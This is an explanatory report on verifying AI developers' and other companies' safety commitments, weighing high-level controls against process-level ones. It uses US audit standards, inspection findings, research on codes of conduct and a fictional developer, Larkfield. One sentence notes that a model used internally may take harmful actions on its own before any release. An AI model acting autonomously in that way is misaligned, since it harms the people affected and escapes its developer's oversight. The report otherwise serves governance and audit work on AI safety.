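# Whether high-level safety commitments need paired process-level controls to be verified

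## High-level commitments, process controls and what it means to verify them

A safety commitment is a company's promise to limit some harm that its work could cause. Companies in many industries make such promises through codes of conduct, whistleblower policies and board oversight. Developers of advanced AI models also make them in safety frameworks, which are published documents describing how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. These promises tend to be broad, and keeping them depends on narrower procedures, such as logging a complaint when it arrives or collecting a signature before releasing a model to customers.

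Suppose a developer publishes a policy against retaliation and a promise to test its models before release, and an outside reviewer must judge whether it keeps both. The reviewer could read the two documents, interview the executives responsible and check that the board discusses both commitments. Or the reviewer could examine records of individual complaints and releases. Doing both costs more and exposes more confidential material to the reviewer. The dispute is over whether a reviewer can verify a broad commitment on its own, or only together with the procedures meant to carry it out.

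AI companies' past conduct gives some reason to check whether they keep their commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found they had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on watermarking and similar marks of origin, and worst on protecting their models from theft.

### Controls and their levels

Auditors call both the policy and the signature controls. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, use the definition from an international risk-management standard, under which a control is a policy, process or technical measure that modifies a risk. In a safety review, controls are measures meant to reduce risk, and they are the means of keeping a commitment. In the paper's mock example, the objective is to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence,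 that the model is safe enough) accurate after deployment. The five controls for this objective include naming two staff members as monitors, reviewing the threat model every quarter and meeting after each release.

A high-level control, which auditors call an entity-level control, applies across a whole organisation. Examples include a code of conduct, a whistleblower policy and board oversight. A process-level control, such as a required approval before a model's release, sits inside one specific activity. The two have always been parts of one system. *An Introduction to Internal Control*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, uses "internal control" for the whole set of rules, processes and specific procedures in an organisation.

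The two levels are better thought of as ends of a scale. A code of conduct lies near the high-level end. It may affect whether an engineer is willing to cut a corner, but it includes no specific step that would stop the release of an untested model. Closing a company's books at the end of the year is harder to place. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of financial-reporting controls, classes the closing process as entity-level. Yet it also describes the process as a series of specific tasks, including entering totals in the ledger, authorising journal entries and recording adjustments.

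Controls at AI companies are also hard to assign to a single level. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks and their controls into model, system and governance levels. It puts release gates, the checkpoints a model must pass before launch, at the governance level with board oversight. But the approval a release gate requires can also be correctly classified as a process-level control under the definitions above, because it applies to one model on one day.

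A whistleblower policy can also combine a high-level commitment with process-level controls. Its ban on retaliation covers everyone in the company, but the same document may include procedures that name who receives a report, set a deadline for answering it and require someone to review later decisions about the reporter's pay and promotion. A reviewer who tests "the policy" may therefore already be testing process-level controls without calling them that.

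For this reason, a control's label matters little in financial audit. The PCAOB tells auditors to select controls based on whether they address the assessed risk, whatever the company calls them. A control's precision matters more, meaning how closely it targets a particular failure and so whether it would catch that failure in time.

### Design, operation and assurance

A control can fail in its design or in its operation, and auditors test for each separately. When they test design effectiveness, they assess whether the control would achieve its purpose if people with the necessary authority and competence followed it exactly. They then test operating effectiveness by checking whether people carry out the control as designed and have that authority and competence.

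An approval form for new models can fail in its design or in its operation. If the form has no place for test results, an executive can complete it properly without ever seeing them, which is a design fault. If the form is sound but a manager has been signing it the week after launch, the fault is in its operation. A new form would fix only the first problem.

Auditors often examine a control through a walkthrough, in which they follow a single transaction from its origin to the final accounts, using the same documents and systems that staff use. They question staff, watch them work, read the paperwork and sometimes perform the control again. The PCAOB treats this as ordinarily sufficient for judging a control's design. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to follow one model from the end of training, through its tests and approvals, to launch.

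Verification produces assurance, the degree of confidence that a reviewer's conclusion entitles other people to have. Assurance is never total. A US auditor of financial controls aims for "reasonable assurance", and in many fields a reviewer may do less work and offer a weaker grade, "limited assurance". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step assurance scale for frontier AI companies, which it defines as developers of general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

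The two lower steps are directly relevant to the promise to test before release. At the lowest, a small team spends perhaps a few weeks on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. It can notice dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. According to Brundage and colleagues, it cannot detect gaps between the documentation and what staff do. At the next step, auditors work for months, read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff in several departments. They could then confirm that the company followed its release gate for a given deployment, but they would still miss sophisticated fraud and problems in areas they had not sampled. The two upper steps aim to rule out deliberate concealment, but Brundage and colleagues considered neither feasible as of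 January 2026.

The scale is a proposal based largely on practice in other industries, so its lists describe what each step is expected to catch. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest step as the baseline for frontier AI generally, but by their own account a review at that step could not establish that a developer keeps a promise to test first.

### Existence, compliance and adequacy

"We verified the commitment" can mean that the commitment exists, that people follow it, or that following it is enough to achieve its safety goal. Each claim needs different evidence, and confusing them can seriously mislead readers.

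A reviewer cannot always assume that a control exists. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's scorecard, graded nine AI companies in July 2026 and found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese developer Z.ai. Where a document does exist, its wording can change. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every retrievable public version of AI developers' safety frameworks and found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Such changes can alter what a developer has promised, so a reviewer has to establish which text was in force on which dates before testing anything against it.

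Compliance means that people do what the text requires, and a well-written policy does not guarantee it. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores, but judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The Institute judged from outside, using public material and a company survey, and did not test how Meta handled particular reports. Even so, its assessment shows that a good score for a policy's text is not evidence that the company follows it. Homewood and colleagues reach a similar view about high-level documents in general. They argue that a reviewer who sees only organisation charts, board minutes and public statements can offer limited assurance of compliance, because the logs and internal messages that would reveal a lapse are missing.

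Another question is whether the commitment is adequate, meaning that it would keep risk acceptably low if everybody honoured it. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but found no procedure linking a breach of them to the decision to deploy. If that is right, xAI could follow its framework fully and still release a model that had crossed a threshold.

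Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company implements it are sufficient for the risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, by confirming the company's specific claims and evaluating its practices against outside standards.

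A reviewer judges a control's design effectiveness against the purpose the company gave it, and its adequacy against the risk. Suppose a company promises to test its models before release. A release gate that reliably blocks every model without an approved test report is well designed for that purpose. But if the tests are weak, the gate is inadequate, because it can work exactly as designed without making the public any safer.

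*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that outsiders often could not tell whether the planned response was adequate or whether the company had kept its word. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every best practice its peers already use would have scored 54%, so the industry could already fix much of the shortfall.

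### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks share a basic mechanism. The developer names capabilities that would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It commits to testing whether a model has reached the threshold, and states what safeguards must then be in place. The evaluation organisation METR compared the documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements:

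| Element | Frameworks containing it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as board or third-party oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
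| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

These documents contain both high-level and process-level material. Every framework addresses accountability, mostly at the level of the whole organisation. Rules on when to test and when to stop a launch are much closer to procedures, and a quarter of the frameworks lack them.

In September 2026, Zhu again counted twelve developers with a published framework. Zhu overstates the coverage in writing that every major frontier developer publishes one. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found none at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and had urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Frameworks and whistleblower protections now recur across frontier AI laws, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* shows, but outside checking has developed more slowly. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence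 that anyone's assurance work covered compliance with the frameworks.

### Larkfield and the possible answers

An invented company makes the choices easier to follow. Larkfield trains frontier models, uses them in its own research and sells access to them. It has made two commitments:

- **Commitment A:** staff can report safety concerns without retaliation.
- **Commitment B:** Larkfield will not release a frontier model, or put it into wide use inside the company, until staff have finished the dangerous-capability tests and the company has approved the results.

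B covers internal use because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Staff may misuse it, thieves may copy it, or it may take harmful actions on its own. Gomez and colleagues note that outside assurance has largely not addressed these risks.

| | Does the commitment exist? | Do people follow it? | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A policy is in force and covers the staff concerned | Nobody who reported a concern suffered for it | Staff who see a danger do speak up, and somebody with authority acts |
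| **B** | The framework requires tests and approval before release and before wide internal use | For each model, testing and approval came before the first day of use | The tests would reveal a dangerous capability, and the company would then hold the model back |

A reviewer doing a compliance review of Larkfield has to fill in the first two columns. The last column is part of an adequacy review. Which controls to test is still an open question, with four defensible answers.

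The reviewer could test only the high-level controls, which are the anti-retaliation policy, the framework and the board's oversight of both. This takes little work, exposes few secrets and stays close to the promises the public has read. A stricter reviewer would always test process-level controls as well, checking the policy against the handling of individual reports and the framework against the release records, because either level can look sound while the other fails. A third reviewer would test only the processes, reasoning that if every model was tested and approved before its launch, Larkfield kept commitment B, whatever the tone of its code of conduct.

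Alternatively, the reviewer could choose controls by their precision, testing whichever one would catch the failure in time, whatever its level. US financial auditors do roughly this when they look for errors in company accounts. A reviewer who did the same at Larkfield might well test A and B differently.

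## When audit standards let a high-level control stand alone

From 2004 to 2007, US auditors worked under a rule close to the stricter reviewer's position, in which testing controls at the top of a company was never enough to support an opinion on its controls. The PCAOB then adopted a new rule that lets auditors choose controls by their precision, so some high-level controls can stand alone. Both rules, and the trouble auditors had applying them, are relevant to how a reviewer might approach Larkfield.

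### The rule of 2004

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of a public company to assess its financial-reporting controls every year, and requires the auditors of larger companies to report on the result. The PCAOB wrote Auditing Standard No. 2 to govern this new kind of audit. The standard's text is in the *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets and has to approve the PCAOB's standards.

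At the time, the PCAOB called high-level controls "company-level controls". Its list included tone at the top, codes of conduct, fraud-prevention programmes, internal audit, board-approved policies on risk and the process of closing the books. In paragraph 52, the PCAOB suggested testing these first, because a weakness in them could change how the auditor judged the controls below them. But under paragraph 54, auditors who had tested only these controls did not have enough evidence to give an opinion on whether a company's financial-reporting controls worked.

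The explanatory appendix to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* describes 189 comment letters on the draft. Many companies objected that auditors would repeat work managers had already done, at great expense. Some wanted auditors to check only the managers' own assessment and testing, and others wanted them to use a risk analysis to select a few controls to test. The PCAOB refused, reasoning that people who read an auditor's opinion would expect the auditor to have tested the controls, and that anything less would give them false confidence. The investors who wrote in agreed and accepted that they would pay for the extra work.

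This is a good argument for testing controls directly, but a weaker one for always testing at a lower level. If a high-level control would catch the error, an auditor who tests it thoroughly has not misled anybody.

Paragraph 54 also applied only to an opinion on a company's whole system of controls. For any single objective, paragraph 51 already let auditors leave out some controls if others achieved the same thing. The later rule built on that idea.

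### Cost and the revision of 2007

In the release that accompanied *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), the PCAOB reported that the audits had improved financial reporting and made companies pay more attention to their controls. But costs had been "greater than expected", and auditors had sometimes done more work than an effective audit seemed to need. The PCAOB wanted the new standard to remove that extra work and make auditors more likely to find serious weaknesses before they led to false accounts. In the PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*, a board member hoped auditors would now concentrate on "the mountains, rather than the molehills".

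The PCAOB cited cost, but it also believed that a high-level control could do part of what lower-level controls do, depending on how it was designed and operated. Some high-level controls might fully address a risk, and others might supply part of the evidence an auditor needed.

The PCAOB's draft had also said that high-level controls could reduce testing if they were precise enough. Some commenters wanted clearer directions on how this would work, and others doubted that many high-level controls were that precise. The PCAOB kept its view and responded to the request for directions by dividing high-level controls into three classes. If few high-level controls are precise enough, the new rule changed daily practice less than its wording suggests.

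Auditing Standard No. 5 replaced the 2004 standard and is now called AS 2201. Its next amendments take effect on 15 December 2026, as part of a wider package on quality control at audit firms. They change paragraph .09, on planning the audit, and add a paragraph .99, but don't change the rules on choosing controls.

### Three classes of high-level control

Under AS 2201 an auditor reasons from the top down. The auditor starts with the financial statements and the overall risks, looks at high-level controls, and then moves to individual accounts and the claims they contain, such as the claim that recorded sales really took place. For each important claim, the auditor tests controls that adequately address the risk of a false figure. Paragraph .23 sets out how much a high-level control can contribute:

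| Class of high-level control | Example | Effect on other testing |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Management's attitude to honest reporting | May change which other controls the auditor tests, and how thoroughly |
| Monitoring other controls | Internal audit's checks on lower-level controls | May reduce the testing of those controls |
| Precise enough alone | A year-end check that would catch a material error in interest expense | Removes the need to test other controls for that risk |

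Indirect controls matter, but they can't reliably catch a particular error. In its *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), written for managers assessing their own companies, the SEC explains that a control may become less effective as its connection to a figure in the accounts becomes more indirect. The SEC thought managers were unlikely to find indirect controls alone adequate for a specific risk. Its example of a direct control is a procedure to make sure that staff count and record the year's stock properly, which is linked to the stock figure more directly than a code of conduct is.

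With monitoring controls, the auditor combines evidence from two levels. Suppose internal auditors regularly check whether staff match invoices to deliveries. If the outside auditor finds that these checks work, that is some evidence that the matching works too. The outside auditor still has to test the matching, but can test less of it, and the PCAOB expected the reduction to be substantial in some cases. So for monitoring controls, US auditors need what this report calls a paired test.

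A control in the third class can stand alone. The SEC uses interest expense as an example, where a control in the year-end closing process might cover the whole risk of a material error. This is plausible because someone who knows a company's loans and rates can estimate what the figure should be. Managers who are satisfied with that control may not need to identify others for the same risk.

The SEC was advising people who see their company's controls every day. The PCAOB said outside auditors need to question staff, inspect documents and follow transactions themselves, partly because they lack that daily exposure. A reviewer visiting an AI developer for a few weeks would be in the auditor's position.

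Under paragraph .41, a control's label, such as preventive, detective, entity-level or transaction-level, does not determine whether auditors should test it. They do not need to test every control that addresses a risk, or test duplicates unless the company needs the duplication. But they must directly test the controls they choose. Under paragraph B9, they cannot conclude that a control works merely because they found no errors in the accounts. For the same reason, a year without a known accident at Larkfield would be poor evidence that its release gate works.

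ISA 315, the international auditing standard on identifying risks, draws a similar line between direct and indirect controls. According to a guide from ACCA, an accountancy body, the control environment, the company's own risk assessment and its monitoring of controls consist mainly of indirect controls. The auditor's understanding of these components tends to affect the auditor's view of risk across the financial statements as a whole. The guide says the information system and communication consist mainly of direct controls.

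A companion standard, ISA 330, covers the auditor's response to those risks. The IAASB's *Proposed ISA 315 (Revised)* (2019) notes that ISA 330 requires an overall response where the risk affects the financial statements as a whole. A poor attitude among senior managers could affect any account, so it would be a reason to change the whole audit, though the auditor could not tell from it which figure was wrong.

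The PCAOB, the SEC and the international standards all treat indirect controls as important background. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the PCAOB and the SEC coordinated their 2007 texts closely, and many commenters on the PCAOB's draft had asked it to adopt the SEC's distinction between direct and indirect controls.

### The duty to look at the top

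Even when auditors may skip other tests, paragraph .25 of AS 2201 requires them to evaluate the control environment, the attitudes and oversight at the top of a company that shape how people treat its controls. This applies however good the lower-level controls appear. The auditor has to assess whether management's philosophy and style support effective controls, whether people, especially those at the top, understand and share sound ethical values, and whether the board or its audit committee understands and performs its oversight role.

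An auditor may not need to test lower-level controls if a precise high-level control covers the same risk, but must examine the control environment whatever lower-level controls are in place. One good reason for this requirement is that senior managers can override procedures. A signature may be genuine and on time but still mean little if the signer had been told that refusing would end their career.

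A similar idea underlies the framework that many US companies use to judge their controls. COSO, a committee of professional organisations, published it in 1992 and revised it in 2013. COSO's *Internal Control-Integrated Framework* divides a system of internal control into five components:

- the control environment
- risk assessment
- control activities, which include approvals and reconciliations
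- information and communication
- monitoring activities

COSO considers a system effective only if each of its five components is "present" and "functioning" and all five are "operating together". A component is present if the company has designed it and put it in place, and functioning if it continues to exist in operations. The components operate together if they jointly reduce the risk of missing an objective to an acceptable level. COSO warns against considering them separately, because each depends on the others. The control environment, for example, includes standards of conduct, performance targets and incentives, and a company that rewards speed above everything else can undermine its own standards.

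COSO defines what makes a company's whole system effective, while the PCAOB's rule helps an auditor decide which controls to test, so COSO's requirement does not bring back paragraph 54. An auditor applies both, because AS 2201 requires the auditor to use the same framework as management. The auditor may skip testing the lower-level controls over interest expense if a precise high-level control covers that risk. But the auditor could not call the company's system effective if it had no functioning control activities, even if it had a good code of conduct.

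This only partly supports the stricter reviewer. COSO requires high-level and process-level controls to work together across the system, but it does not require each high-level control to be tested alongside a paired process-level control. The requirement is a more serious problem for the reviewer who would look only at processes. At Larkfield, that reviewer might find that every release had an approved test report and never learn that executives had pressured the people approving the reports.

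### Judging precision

The 2007 standard let auditors rely on a high-level control if it was precise enough, but they still had to decide how precise was enough. PCAOB staff gave more detailed advice in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), which deals mainly with management reviews. Many high-level controls are reviews of this kind, in which managers compare recorded figures with what they expected and investigate large differences.

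The staff list six factors that can affect how precisely a review targets errors large enough to make the accounts materially wrong:

| Factor | More precise | Less precise |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of the review | Preventing or catching errors | Only identifying and explaining differences |
| Level of aggregation | Sales by location or product line | Total company sales |
| Consistency | Managers perform it routinely | Managers perform it now and then |
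| Connection to the claim | Directly concerns the claim at risk | Concerns a related claim |
| Predictability | Managers can forecast the figure closely | Their forecasts are too rough to reveal a material error |
| Criteria for investigation | Managers follow up differences well below the material amount | They follow up only differences close to it |

The fourth factor is easy to miss. A check on customers' debts may be good at finding errors in the amounts recorded but bad at finding overdue debts that are worth less than recorded because the company is unlikely to collect them.

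The alert doesn't weight these factors or set a passing threshold, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same control. Some cases are still clear, and simple arithmetic shows why the last factor matters so much.

Suppose an error of $10 million would be material to a company's accounts. Each quarter, its finance chief compares sales in three divisions with their forecasts and investigates any difference above $8 million. That threshold is lower than the material amount, but it applies to each division separately. If the forecasts were accurate and each division overstated its sales by $4 million, the finance chief would see three differences of $4 million and investigate none of them, leaving the accounts wrong by $12 million.

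A cruder review of total sales would have worked better here because it would have shown a single $12 million difference. More detail normally makes a review more precise, but the threshold has to fall as the number of separate comparisons rises. With three divisions, errors just under the threshold could add up to almost three times its value. To keep the total within $10 million, the finance chief would need a threshold of about $3.3 million for three divisions, or $1 million for ten. These are worst cases, since errors in different divisions may partly cancel out, but an auditor should not assume that they will, because managers who want to make results look better will tend to push all the errors in the same direction.

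A poor forecast causes a different problem. Suppose one division's real sales were $4 million below forecast and its managers overstated them by $11 million. The recorded figure would be only $7 million above forecast, so the finance chief would not investigate it, even though this error alone is larger than the material amount. Lowering the threshold would help here, but it would also produce many false alarms if sales often miss the forecast by several million dollars.

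The SEC said in 2007 that a high-level review may be able to detect errors in principle but still be inadequate if too large an error could build up before anyone noticed.

Larkfield's commitment B has no equivalent of the $10 million. Releasing a single frontier model without finished tests and approval breaks the commitment, so a reviewer couldn't safely ignore any breach as too small. A board committee that discusses only the most important launches each quarter would be an imprecise control. It might miss a minor launch, and it might learn of a major one after customers had been using the model for weeks. An automatic block on every launch that lacks an approved report would be far more precise, even if the company applied it everywhere and called it a high-level control.

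### What standing alone still involves

A review with a sensible threshold can still fail if nobody performs it properly. The PCAOB staff illustrate how an auditor might test such a review with the example of a company that has four similar branches. Every month, each branch's controller compares expenses such as salaries and utilities with the previous year and the forecast, investigates differences above a set amount, and discusses the results with the chief financial officer.

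The auditor asks whether the threshold would catch errors that could become material individually or together. For selected months, the auditor repeats the controller's analysis to see whether it produces the same differences and conclusions. The auditor also observes some of the discussions or reads summaries, and checks what corrective action followed. A signature on the review is little or no evidence by itself that the control works. The number of months to select and the weight to give each kind of evidence are separate questions about the amount of testing.

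This illustration works partly because salaries and utility bills are easy to predict. The staff warn that a comparison with a budget may not be precise enough for more complex accounts, so the auditor may need to test it together with other controls. In another of their examples, a senior person's review of the total in a complicated income-tax calculation may need support from controls over key parts of the calculation.

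Even a precise review depends on the information managers use. If a computer report leaves out one branch's expenses, the finance chief can study it carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. An auditor who relies on the review must also test the controls over the report's completeness and accuracy.

When a high-level control stands alone, the auditor can skip other controls that address the same risk, but not the controls it depends on. The same issue would arise if an AI developer's board reviewed a dashboard of safety tests. The reviewer would have to find out who enters the results, whether the dashboard includes every model, and whether anyone can change a result without leaving a record.

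### Lower-risk locations

Auditors may also be able to rely on high-level controls when a company has many offices. Under paragraph B11 of AS 2201, an auditor may first consider whether testing entity-level controls provides enough evidence about lower-risk locations. These include controls meant to ensure that suitable procedures exist throughout the organisation. The auditor may leave out a location entirely if it could not reasonably cause a material error, alone or combined with others.

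This was part of the wider change in 2007. When the SEC (2007) considered the new standard, it said the PCAOB was refocusing tests at multiple locations on "risk rather than coverage". Auditors no longer had to cover a large share of the company for its own sake, but they had to look harder at the places where something could go badly wrong.

In the PCAOB staff's illustration, the auditor first tests controls over specific risks that could produce a material error. For the remaining locations that matter, the auditor may rely on entity-level controls if they are precise enough to detect material errors across those locations. Where locations share central systems and uniform procedures, the auditor may instead test the common controls. The auditor must reconsider the plan if new information shows that a location is riskier than expected or that its procedures differ from the others.

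Inspectors found that some audit firms had tested a sample of locations and applied the results to the rest without checking that all of them used the same controls. Others had left locations out with no reasonable basis.

### What inspectors found

The PCAOB inspects audit firms' work, and its findings provide some evidence of how well auditors applied the 2007 rule. Its *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) covers 309 audits by eight US firms, mostly of accounts for years ending in 2009. In 46 of them, or 15%, inspectors concluded that the firm had issued its opinion on the company's controls without enough evidence. They found less serious faults in the testing of controls in another 50 audits.

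Of the 46 audits, 39 also lacked enough evidence for the opinion on the accounts. The two failures are connected because auditors check fewer of a company's figures when they believe its controls work. If they have tested the controls badly, they may also have checked too few figures. Inspectors saw this in some audits of pension-plan assets, where firms had chosen smaller samples because they were relying on controls that their tests did not support.

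The 2013 alert repeated these figures and singled out one cause, which was that some firms had misapplied the top-down approach by putting too much emphasis on management reviews without considering whether the reviews adequately addressed the risks. The inspection report gives examples. One team tested a review by reading meeting notes to confirm that the right people had attended and had discussed certain balances. In another case, executives compared results with forecasts but had set no threshold above which managers had to explain a difference in writing. Other auditors accepted managers' explanations without looking for evidence to confirm them, or never tested the computer reports used in the review.

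These examples show that the precision test is easy to misapply. Auditors can confirm that a management review covers much of the business and has a complete record of meetings and signatures, and still not know whether it would have caught an error. The review looks efficient to test because of that broad coverage and tidy record.

The figures are weaker evidence than the examples. They are not failure rates for all US audits, because the eight firms were not a random sample and, as Deloitte's *Information for audit committees about the PCAOB inspection process* explains, the PCAOB generally chooses audits for inspection according to risk. They also don't show that 46 companies had bad controls or false accounts. An auditor can reach the right opinion without enough evidence, and the PCAOB specified that its findings concerned the auditors' work.

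The report also does not count how many of the 46 failures came from relying too heavily on management reviews. Inspectors found at least two of the common types of fault in 32 of them, and those types also included out-of-date testing and misplaced trust in other people's work. The PCAOB listed staff losses, heavy workloads, poor training and misuse of the top-down approach as possible root causes.

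Above all, the figures cannot show whether the 2007 rule was worse than the 2004 standard it replaced, because they include no comparable group of audits from before the change. The share of inspected audits with unsupported opinions on controls rose to about 22% in the 2011 inspections (not all of those reports were final), but both years in that comparison came after the change. Auditors who had to test more process-level controls might have made fewer of these mistakes, or they might have made the same mistakes in more places.

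PCAOB staff responded in the 2013 alert by explaining how to judge a review's precision. They left auditors free to rely on a high-level control that is precise enough, and the PCAOB did not bring back paragraph 54.

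## Testing a code of conduct or a whistleblower channel

A code of conduct or a whistleblower policy is usually an indirect control, so a US auditor could not rely on it alone to catch a particular error. But at Larkfield the whistleblower policy is one of the promises, so a reviewer has to test it. Financial audit offers little guidance on how to do this. Soltes (2018) points out in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, a field study of company hotlines, that auditors assessing internal controls have not traditionally had to check whether the hotline works.

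US prosecutors have a more useful list of questions in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). When they decide whether to charge a company, they consider how good its compliance programme was at the time of the offence and how good it is now. The September 2024 version was still guiding assessments in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite reduced enforcement strong compliance programs remain essential*.

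The questions come under three headings: whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors use them after something has gone wrong, and the list has no pass mark. A reviewer who wants to use the questions beforehand has to turn them into tests.

### Six steps for a code of conduct

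| Step | What the reviewer does | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and approval | Reads the code and the board minutes approving it | The code was in force on a known date, with the board's authority | Whether anyone else has read it |
| Distribution and acknowledgement | Compares signed acknowledgements with the staff list | Staff received it | Whether they understood it |
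| Training | Checks attendance, course material and test scores | Staff could answer the questions on the day | Whether they remember or believe the answers |
| Staff understanding | Interviews staff or surveys them anonymously | What staff know, and what they expect to happen if they speak up | What they would do under pressure |
| Handling of breaches | Follows known breaches from discovery to penalty | The company enforced the code in those cases | Breaches that nobody reported |
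| Senior offenders | Compares penalties across ranks and asks for waivers | Senior people got no special treatment in those cases | Matters settled before anyone opened a file |

The first step often finds gaps. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a review of large companies' codes by LRN, a compliance-training firm. Only 57% of the codes had a strong non-retaliation policy, 48% covered contractors and other third parties, and 17% explained how the company investigates misconduct. A code without an investigation procedure makes the fifth step harder because the reviewer has no written standard to compare the cases with.

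For the fourth step, a reviewer can describe a situation, such as a manager altering a test result, and ask what an engineer who noticed could do and what would probably happen next. The reviewer learns more this way than by asking people whether they know the code, since most will say yes. An anonymous survey reaches more people than interviews, but an interviewer can ask why someone expects trouble.

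Prosecutors also ask whether a company has punished similar misconduct consistently. Senior offenders are few, so the reviewer will usually have to compare individual cases instead of averages. The reviewer should request records of formal waivers separately. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) recounts that Enron's directors waived parts of its code for the chief financial officer before the company collapsed. US public companies must now disclose waivers for senior managers, but a privately held AI developer may have no such duty.

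Testing a code of conduct or a whistleblower channel mostly means testing the process-level controls paired with it, because particular procedures produce the acknowledgements, training records and disciplinary files that a reviewer checks. The staff survey is an exception, because it measures attitudes across the company directly. Without these steps, the reviewer has only the text of the commitment and the record of its approval. Reading those can show that a commitment fails, for instance because the ban on retaliation leaves out contractors, but it can't show that anyone keeps it.

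### Whether codes change behaviour

Researchers disagree about how effective codes of conduct are. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies. In 35% of them, researchers found codes effective. They found a weak positive relationship in 16%, no significant relationship in 33% and mixed results in 14%. One study suggested that codes could be counterproductive.

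Some of this spread comes from the methods. The studies measured outcomes as different as fraud, child labour and corporate reputation, and 61% of them relied on people's perceptions. Counting studies is also a crude way to combine evidence, because a small study can miss a real effect and be counted as finding no relationship.

A meta-analysis partly avoids that problem by pooling effect sizes. In one, Schell-Busey found that codes, their enforcement and support from top managers all had positive, significant effects on ethical decisions and behaviour. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later paper on code enforcement, cautions that the pooled evidence on strong enforcement comes from a limited number of studies.

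The most useful study for a reviewer is Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, because it separates the document from what managers do with it. Kaptein sent questionnaires to 3,075 people chosen to represent US organisations with more than 200 employees, and 2,390 replied. They reported how often they had seen various kinds of misconduct at work in the past year. Kaptein then added possible explanations to a statistical model one at a time:

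| Factors in the model | Share of the variation in observed misconduct explained |
|---|---|
| Respondent's age, sex, location and rank | 0.5% |
| + whether a code exists | 2.4% |
| + how often the company communicates about it | 5.1% |
| + how clear, accessible and useful the communication is | 16.0% |
| + how many issues the code covers | 17.7% |
| + how well senior and local managers support it | 30.9% |

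These figures depend on the order in which Kaptein added the factors. When the code's content came straight after its existence, content raised the share of variation in misconduct explained by about 10 percentage points instead of less than two. But the existence of a code still explained very little, and supportive local managers had the strongest link with low misconduct.

The same people rated their managers and reported the misconduct, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Seeing a colleague cheat may lower someone's opinion of the managers. Even so, a reviewer who confirms only that a code exists has checked the factor with the weakest link to behaviour.

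### Five steps for a reporting channel

A whistleblower channel is easier to test than a code of conduct because each report is supposed to trigger a specific response. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask whether staff know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether the company tests it, for example by tracking a report from start to finish. A reviewer can do the same in five steps.

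One way to test a whistleblower channel is to submit a test report. Soltes drew a random sample of 250 large and mid-sized US companies and sent nearly all of them four invented queries, about bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. He also tried their phone lines and web links. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a broken link or an email address that bounced messages.

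Some channels described as anonymous weren't. An employee at one company used caller ID to call Soltes back, and another company accepted messages only from staff email accounts. He also found that companies with a lower predicted risk of weak financial controls were more likely to have obstacles to reporting, so good controls elsewhere may not indicate a working hotline.

Soltes phrased his test reports as questions about things that might happen, partly so that no company would start an expensive investigation. A reviewer inside an AI developer could also agree on the test with one board member beforehand and avoid accusing a real person.

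To check whether the company investigates real complaints, the reviewer picks closed cases from the log and follows each one from intake to outcome, checking who decided whether to investigate, whom the investigators interviewed, what they concluded and what changed afterwards. A successful test of the line provides little evidence of this, since it proves only that the line was open and somebody answered.

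Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home-security company whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. The manager said nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. Staff had called more than seven times over two years about one scheme, which eventually cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000. A test call to the hotline would probably have gone through without trouble.

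The sample should include anonymous reports. The Journal of Accountancy describes research in which audit committee members found anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to spend resources on them. The journal recommends the same investigative steps for anonymous and named reports.

The log may be badly incomplete. Only three in every 100 reports of internal misconduct reached a company hotline, according to the Ethics Resource Center (2010). A reviewer should therefore ask managers about concerns that staff raised with them directly, and check whether the log includes them.

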